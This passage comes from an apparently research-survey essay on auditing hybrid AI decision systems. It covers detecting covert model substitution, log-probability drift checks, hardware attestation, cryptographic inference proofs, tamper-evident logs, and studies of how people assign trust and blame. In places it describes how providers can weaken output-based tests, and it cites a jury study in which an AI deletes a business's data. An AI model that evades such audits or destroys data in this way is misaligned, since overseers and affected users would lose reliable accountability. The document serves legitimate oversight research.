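A failed test shows that something differs, but it may not be the model. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model and only added an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time.

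The same method can estimate the share of requests that go to a declared fallback model. In simulations with 500 replies to each question, the typical error was under two percentage points. That is accurate enough to check a provider that diverts a fifth of its traffic at busy times, but far too coarse to check Anthropic's estimate that its hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. A request to pick a letter wouldn't have triggered that safeguard anyway.

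*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for whether a service sometimes substitutes another model for the one it advertises, while allowing for honest differences in settings. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each reply is under it. Different settings shift the improbability of the whole batch, whereas occasional replies from another model stand out individually, so the test corrects for the shift and counts the replies that are still very improbable. On 26 honest services, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. When another model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, but almost never in one of the others. Two older tests had no power to detect substitution at that rate once they allowed for the same range of honest settings.

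*AgentProv* (2026) also warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag honest providers. Its method identifies a model by which tools the model calls, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs tested.

Some real services fail these tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the replies come from. Of 24 model offerings, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. On services the researchers set up themselves, the same method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, so false alarms are unlikely to explain 11 failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, so its label may well have been correct, yet its score on medical exam questions fell from 83.8% on Google's own service to about 37%.

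A provider that wants to hide a substitution can weaken tests based on outputs, so passing them doesn't guarantee that the provider used the model it disclosed. These tests also rely on many requests to a service, so a customer can't use them to determine which model wrote one particular answer.

### Token probabilities, seeds and reasoning summaries

Some services return extra numbers with each token, which is a word or part of a word. These are log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of the top candidates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect changes over time. They repeatedly send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and compare two periods:

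S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's average log probabilities in the first and second periods, and n is the number of tokens. To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the samples between the periods many times and recalculate S each time.

In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as one extra training step. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for a leading text-based test. The researchers monitored 189 model offerings for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked two providers about earlier changes, both said they couldn't share details.

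The method works on closed models because it compares a service's current behavior with its past behavior. But it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the offerings the researchers could reach through the OpenRouter marketplace returned log probabilities.

An auditor can check a single reply if the provider shares its random seed. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a seed. With the seed and a trusted copy of the model, the auditor can work out which token should have come next at every point in the reply. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. With about 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly detect a model quantized to 4 bits per weight.

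Providers of closed models can't give auditors a copy to run, but some now show users a summary of the model's reasoning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, presented an audit that uses only these summaries. The provider has to cooperate beforehand. For each model, a trusted auditor makes a secret list of about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model use listed tokens more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary and compares the count with what is normal for the claimed model.

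With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, this audit caught an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on code. The models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones. The audit also verifies only the summary, so it provides no evidence about an answer written by a different component.

### Hardware that attests to what ran

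A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can make a second file with the same one. The check works like this:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. That software checks the hash of the model's weights.
3. The processor signs a report of what it loaded, using a key protected by the hardware.
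4. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software and model.

In a test by Cai and colleagues on a small model, the sealed environment reduced output by less than 3% with 64 requests running at once and by about 15% with only one. For a closed model, the hash can show that the same weights ran every time under a given name, but outsiders can't use it to check how good those weights are or whether they are the ones the company tested.

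*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that the auditor also has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks, and that the approach doesn't extend to some AI chips, such as Google's TPUs.

Attestation can cover other parts of a hybrid system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a signed bundle for each grant application. An outsider could use the bundle to check that the system loaded the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt, that it evaluated the application on file, and that nobody edited its output afterwards. The bundle wouldn't show whether the funding panel followed the AI's assessment.

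### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them, and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The proof turns the model's arithmetic into polynomial equations. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the two sides of an equation match at a point chosen at random from an enormous range, they are almost certainly the same polynomial.

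Proofs for large models used to be impractically slow. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) describes a system that proved a 32-billion-parameter model's computation over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. Per parameter and token, the system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, a well-known 2024 system. Its proof covers every generated token, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, but the file is about 135 megabytes, and making it takes over 40 times as long as producing the answer.

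Sable's proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so the provider has to serve that version, which chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to expose a closed model. Solberg therefore recommends the system for open-weight models. FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but Solberg notes that by default each proof checks only one token.

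Song designed FlashProve-Next for closed models as companies already serve them. It proves only a random sample of the computation, and at the default settings a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, which makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. The default is strict enough to catch a complete switch to a cheaper model, but it wouldn't show which model wrote a particular sentence.

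A proof also doesn't show that the model's input was correct. The lender could prove that risk model 7.1 computed 0.31 from an income of 2,600, even if the applicant lost her loan because that income figure was outdated.

### Logs that reveal later changes

Once the applicant complains, the lender might be tempted to edit its decision record. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by calculating each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

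hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

H is the hash function, rᵢ is entry i, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. *Mandato* (2026) uses this formula to record decisions about AI agents' actions. Here are three entries from the loan case, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income lookup returns 2,600; record dated 4 February 2025 | 0000 | 7c1e |
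| 2 | Risk model 7.1 returns 0.31 | 7c1e | b094 |
| 3 | Reviewer 118 confirms the refusal; file open for 48 seconds | b094 | 52fa |

Suppose the lender changes the date in entry 1 to August 2026. The hash of entry 1 is now, say, e3d7, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e, so the two don't match. The lender could recalculate all three hashes, but the last one would no longer be 52fa, and an outsider who already has 52fa would notice the difference.

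If the lender deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes such a chain for an assistant that watches the user's screen, and it acknowledges this gap. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that anyone who holds a later record or the latest hash can detect that a record was removed.

The lender therefore has to give the latest hash to someone else. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's integrity checks for its cloud logs require users to trust Amazon, which doesn't work if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The lender could send its hashes to an independent timestamping service. It could also send the applicant a digitally signed receipt with her refusal, containing the hash of her record. If the lender later produced a different record, she could prove that the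 record had changed.

A Merkle tree lets each applicant check her own record without seeing anyone else's. The lender hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For the three entries above, it would combine the first two hashes, then combine the result with the third. To show that one record is among a million, the lender needs to supply only about 20 hashes, from which the applicant can recalculate the published root. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) explains that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates, uses the same structure.

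None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the lender wrote it. If the software records "Reviewer 118 confirms the refusal" when nobody opened the file, the chain will preserve the false entry. Song objects to signed receipts for AI answers on similar grounds, since they come from the party under suspicion. Even in a flawless hash chain, X's moderation statements would have contradicted its own report. The chain also won't show a gap where an event was never logged.

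### Rules, documents and reviewers

Rules are the easiest component to check. An auditor who has the rule, the limit and the input can rerun the rule and should get the same result. For example, 0.31 is above a limit of 0.30, so the rule proposes refusal. The auditor also needs evidence that the limit was 0.30 on the day of the decision, which the lender can provide by publishing a hash of its rules each time they change. The lender should add a random string before hashing. Without it, an outsider who knew the wording could find the limit by trying every value from 0.01 to 0.99. The same method works for a router made of ordinary code.

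The log can include a hash of each retrieved document. If the income supplier still has the original, the auditor can confirm that it matches the hash in the lender's log. The stale record would pass this check. A date and signature from the supplier would be more useful, because the lender couldn't have produced them itself. Finding out whether the document affected the output still requires running the system without it.

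The auditor also has to check each hand-off between components. Proving the model's computation and rerunning the rule establish little unless the rule received the same 0.31 that the model produced. In the comparison system that Handschuh and colleagues described, the surrounding program edited the model's verdict before passing it to the rules, so separate checks of the model and the rules could both have passed without revealing the edit.

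An auditor can't check a human reviewer by rerunning them or comparing hashes, as they might with software. A login record shows whose account confirmed the refusal, but any evidence that the person reviewed the file is indirect. A lender can test its own staff by adding files with known errors to the review queue. For an outside check, the auditor should choose these files, and nobody at the lender should know which ones they are.

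Suppose the auditor plants errors in 30 cases and the lender's reviewers catch 18. Their true catch rate is then probably between about 42% and 75%, so the auditor can reject the claim that they sign everything. But this result describes the reviewers as a group and doesn't show how one of them handled the applicant's file. An automatic check for old records could also have caught those 18 errors without anyone reading the cases.

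Staffing records provide a cruder check. If the lender reports 60,000 human reviews in a month and employs five reviewers for 160 hours each, the reviewers spent an average of at most 48 seconds on each file. Staffing records would be harder to falsify than the review log because the lender also has to report its payroll to the tax authority.

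## What users and overseers do with the information

Suppose the lender correctly tells the applicant which component made the decision to refuse her, and an auditor has confirmed it. The information might change how much she trusts the lender, and it might also help her decide whether to challenge the refusal. Researchers have mostly measured trust.

### Content moderation

Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes an experiment, published in 2022 by Marie Ozanne and colleagues at Cornell University, in which nearly 400 people tried what they thought was a new social network for sharing pictures of food. Over two days, each participant saw a moderated comment that was either clearly or ambiguously harassing. The site attributed the moderation to other users, to an AI or to no one.

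Participants questioned the AI's moderation decision more than the same decision from other users or an unnamed source when a comment was ambiguous, but trusted all three about equally when it was clearly harassment. Naming the AI therefore reduced trust only in ambiguous cases, where people have the most reason to ask who decided.

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, assigned 676 people to 18 conditions. The moderator was an AI, a person or both, and either flagged or didn't flag posts that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts. On average, participants trusted the AI as much as a person. They trusted the AI more if the word "AI" made them think of accuracy and objectivity, and less if it made them think of a machine's trouble with nuance.

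Some participants could also add their own terms to the list of words that the AI used to classify posts. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, these participants trusted the AI as much as a human editor. That trust would be worrying if the added words didn't improve the classifications.

### Judges and doctors who use AI

In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) asked 1,800 Americans to read about a judge setting bail or passing sentence. The ratings below are on a five-point scale.

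| How the judge decided | Legitimacy | Fairness of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| By expertise alone | 3.32 | 3.44 |
| By expertise, after consulting an AI tool | 3.24 | 3.35 |
| By relying fully on the AI tool | 3.14 | 3.21 |

All the differences are statistically significant but small. One reason may be that most of the questions were about judges in general and not about this judge. When participants chose words to describe what they had read, the judge who relied fully on the AI did far worse than the other two.

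Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings than White or Hispanic participants, which Fine and colleagues take as a sign of greater openness to AI in court. But the effect of AI on legitimacy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so Black participants may have rated all the judges higher.

"A judge used AI" can describe very different procedures, and a medical study suggests that people care how the AI is used. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. Average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when an AI highlighted features of the retinal images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly.

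In a second experiment, with 570 people, the researchers also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. Trust was about 4.9 when the doctor looked at the suggested diagnosis and the images together, and about 5.4 when the doctor assessed the images first. In the latter case, the disadvantage of a suggested diagnosis was no longer significant. A hospital could therefore gain some trust by telling patients that its doctors assess the images first, provided its records show that they do.

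Many people may not take in even a simple disclosure. Schaffernak and colleagues questioned respondents who had just read four descriptions of what an AI had done, and excluded those who answered incorrectly. In the first experiment, 95 of 625 respondents failed a question about what the AI had done. In the second, 189 of 850 gave wrong answers about what it had done or when.

Most of these experiments vary how the decision is made as well as what people are told about it, since a judge who follows a tool behaves differently from one who doesn't. A cleaner test would show everyone the same decision and reveal its source to only some of them. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence* cites a study of essay grading that came close to this. Students couldn't reliably tell who had graded their work, but lost confidence in the grades when they learned that an AI had. Other studies it reviews found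 that people considered AI decisions at least as fair as human ones.

### Fewer appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from an AI, according to a November 2026 ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. The same parties decided in every case, so the study tested explanations rather than disclosure of who decided.

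On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 after one of how the AI worked, and 4.33 after one of the recommendation. Much of the gain in trust seems to have come from people feeling respected.

Fewer appeals are an improvement only if people drop the ones they should lose. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, ten of them by mistake. With no explanation, half of each group appeals, so five of the ten mistakes are discovered. A reassuring letter cuts appeals to 30% in both groups. People trust the lender more, but two more of them are left with a wrong refusal. A letter that gave the date of the income record might instead prompt appeals from nine of the ten people refused by mistake and only a few of the others.

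The press release doesn't report whether explanations helped people tell a sound ruling from a mistaken one. That would be more useful for courts to know than the average level of trust.

### Better judgment

Experiments with decision-makers give more direct evidence on judgment. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians ten written cases each. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. The four groups differed only in what they learned about who was responsible.

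| What the physicians learned | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Physician and AI developer are equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Responsibility reminders appear when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The reminders significantly improved both measures. Equal responsibility significantly widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the drop in correct diagnoses could have been due to chance. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Doctors might also learn to ignore reminders that they saw every day. Still, telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not measurably improve their accuracy, so a sentence like "the reviewer makes the final decision" may not be enough to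 keep reviewers careful.

More information about the AI can also make people's judgment worse. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found in a hiring experiment that people who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more and made less use of what only they knew. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a well-written argument for refusing a loan may forget that the local factory has just raised wages.

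On the other hand, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that non-experts made fairer parole decisions when an explanation covered the AI's bias as well as its recommendation. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a plausible reading is that people judge better when they learn about a component's weaknesses than when they read its arguments.

### What the applicant can do

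A useful disclosure gives the applicant something to act on. In the loan case she has three options, and each depends on different information.

To correct the record, she needs the income figure, its date and its source. She can then send a payslip, and the lender can rerun the model and get 0.24.

She can contest the rule if she knows what it is. She is unlikely to overturn a limit of 0.30, which is a business choice, but some rules are illegal. Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026) recounts a case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled in 2023 against the tutoring company iTutorGroup for $365,000. The agency alleged that the company's hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, affecting more than 200 qualified applicants. An applicant told only that "software" had rejected her would have had no reason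 to suspect that her age was the cause.

She can also ask for a person to review the case. This is most useful to someone with a risk of 0.40, whose file nobody saw. The applicant in the loan case has already had a human review, and a second reviewer who saw the same undated figure would probably refuse her again. She needs to ask for a review that takes her payslip into account.

### Rights to an explanation in the EU

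In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that an agency might comply by telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

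That suggestion amounts to a but-for test. The loan applicant would be told, for example, "With your current income, your risk would have been 0.24 and we would have approved the loan." An agency that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court rather than simply refuse, as SCHUFA did. The regulator or court then weighs the two sides' interests.

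*The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) connects the right to an explanation with the GDPR's duty to build data protection into a system from the start. The connection makes sense for hybrid systems, since a lender that never stored the income figure can't later explain how it affected a decision.

Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* is more skeptical. It argues that after-the-fact explanations are too unreliable for finding or overturning unfair decisions, so the right to explanation is feasible only if the model itself is interpretable. That seems too pessimistic about the loan case, because the lender can rerun the model with the correct income without interpreting it. But rerunning one file wouldn't reveal whether the model treats a whole group of people unfairly.

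The ruling interprets a right that applies only to solely automated decisions, so it may not cover some hybrid systems. If the reviewer's confirmation counts as meaningful involvement, the lender can argue that it owes no such explanation.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

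The start date is less clear. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The agreement of May 2026 moved the duties for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. An applicant can therefore argue that the right already applies. The lender can reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules defining those systems are in the postponed chapter. Applicants can't safely count on the right before December 2027.

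The wording also allows the lender to give an accurate but unhelpful answer. It could describe the AI's role as "estimating default risk" without mentioning the outdated record, which came from an ordinary database. The applicant would then have to argue that her income figure was one of the "main elements" of the decision.

### What overseers gain

Disclosure to applicants can also help the lender's engineers. If every refusal letter gives the date of the income record, people with old records will complain about them, and the lender can pass those complaints directly to the team that handles income data. If the letters mention only "our lending system", the lender has to investigate each complaint before it can fix anything.

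An overseer can also use the information to find reviews in which the human had no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. For each one, the screen showed six possible actions, but an AI greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. After a crash that nobody could have prevented, participants with only one choice felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two choices felt about as responsible as those with six.

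A log of these decisions would show a person choosing an action every time. To find the reviews in which that person had no real choice, an overseer would also need a record of which actions were available. Asking reviewers whether they feel responsible could help, but it isn't enough. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could add a useless second option to make it look like there was a choice, and reviewers might then feel responsible for a decision they had no real power over.

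Some errors arise between components, so testing each one separately won't reveal them. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call the accumulated effect of components on one another a cascade. In their invented example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed":

1. A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
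2. An outside service reads all this and classifies it as a mental health crisis.
3. The company's server receives a crisis plan and passes it to a language model.
4. The model writes a therapeutic reply, and the system files a formal report.

Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, but together they turn a moment of stress into an official case. Someone who tested only the language model would find that it followed the plan well, while testing the whole application would reveal the overreaction but not its cause. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to follow data as it passes between components and to test the components in combination.

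The proposal is mostly a research agenda and includes no test of an auditing method. The work could also grow quickly, since ten components that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, even before anyone changes the order or the input. An auditor would probably have to start from real complaints and trace those cases, which again requires a record of each step.

### From naming a component to accountability

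Many people who call for this kind of disclosure hope that it will make someone answer for bad decisions. The argument needs four premises:

1. An accurate disclosure identifies the components that changed the outcome.
2. Each of those components can be traced to a person or organisation that controlled it.
3. Whoever judges the case will assign responsibility in line with that control.
4. The party held responsible can repair the fault or compensate the person harmed.

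A disclosure can be accurate and still omit something that changed the outcome. The label "Claude Fable 5" would have been correct even while a hidden safeguard weakened the answer. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, several components can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, so a lender that names only one is choosing where to direct attention. The premise holds only for disclosures that list every component that made a difference.

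Tracing a component to the party that controlled it gets harder as more companies supply parts. Cobbe, Veale and Singh's 2023 work on algorithmic supply chains, which Neumann and Singh build on, describes an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which an organisation can't see who contributed what. The lender knows which software company rents it a risk model, but may not know which company supplied the model's training data. Usually each company sees and controls only its own part. Somebody controlled each part, but the applicant and even the lender may be unable to find out who.

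The third premise is the weakest, because people don't reliably assign blame according to control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes too much of the blame a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The loan reviewer is in this position, because their name is on the refusal but the date wasn't on their screen.

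Experiments partly support Elish's idea. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, they gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that human member themselves. The researchers found that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and so as less responsible.

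Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They gave each of 300 people one of three accounts of a legal decision that turned out badly. When the AI only organised documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7. When the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors, the reviewer's rating was 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The accounts differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference affected the ratings.

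The two results are compatible. People may blame a human more for a decision made with an AI than for one made with a colleague, and still blame that human less if they learn how small the human's role was. If so, a detailed disclosure could protect the loan reviewer. People told only that "a member of staff confirmed the refusal" may blame the reviewer. If they also learn that the reviewer confirmed it in 48 seconds from a screen that didn't show the date, they may look instead to whoever designed the screen.

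Moving blame from the reviewer to the AI creates a different problem, because an AI can't pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. About 36% gave the AI itself some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again. One participant changed their answer like this:

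| Party | Fault with the AI included | Fault without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 25% |
| Company that deployed the AI | 40% | 30% |
| User of the AI | 35% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | – |

This participant gave the company less fault once the AI was gone. That was an extreme case, but in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some of these jurors had scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but even allowing for that, the victim or the user took on extra fault in 26 of 95 judgments. Extra fault could be expensive for victims, since under the strictest American rule a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing.

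Jurors may also punish reviewers for rejecting an AI's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites US experiments in which jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for doing so. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to confirm whatever the machine proposes.

Finally, the party that gets the blame may be unable to put anything right. The reviewer can't update the income database or redesign the screen, and couldn't compensate many applicants, whereas the lender can do all three.

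### Can naming a component protect the organisation?

A more serious objection is that a lender that says "the algorithm refused you" or "our reviewer refused you" draws attention away from the organisation that chose, connected and profited from all the parts. Either statement might be true and still leave the applicant worse off than a plain "we refused you", which would at least make clear whom to hold responsible.

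One reply is that a disclosure can name the organisation along with the component. The lender could write, "We refused your loan because our system used an income figure from February 2025. We are responsible for checking that such figures are current." Masaar suggests a standard that supports this, under which a company is more responsible if it shaped the system, chose the data and set the terms with clients and suppliers, if it could have foreseen or reduced the harm, and if nobody else holds the records that an affected person would need. By that standard, the lender can't reduce its responsibility by blaming the algorithm, because it controls the algorithm and holds the records. But few companies will send such a letter voluntarily, so regulators or courts would have to require it.

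Another reply is that the law can hold the organisation liable for the faults of its staff and systems, whatever the disclosure contains. US employers are already liable for the fault of their staff. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the victim could claim all the damages from the employer. Courts or legislators could treat an AI system's share in the same way, and it would then matter much less to the applicant whether a juror blamed the model, the reviewer or the lender.

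If the lender has to answer to the applicant for the whole decision, naming components becomes more useful and less risky. The lender can use the record to recover money from a supplier that sent an income update late, while the applicant deals with only one company. Without that rule, a list of components mainly helps the companies blame each other.

Legislators have begun to divide responsibility along the supply chain, but not always among everyone in it. In discrimination cases about important decisions, a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between the developers and deployers of automated decision tools according to their relative fault. In the loan case, that would cover the software company and the lender. The income supplier is probably neither a developer nor a deployer, although the error may have started in its database.
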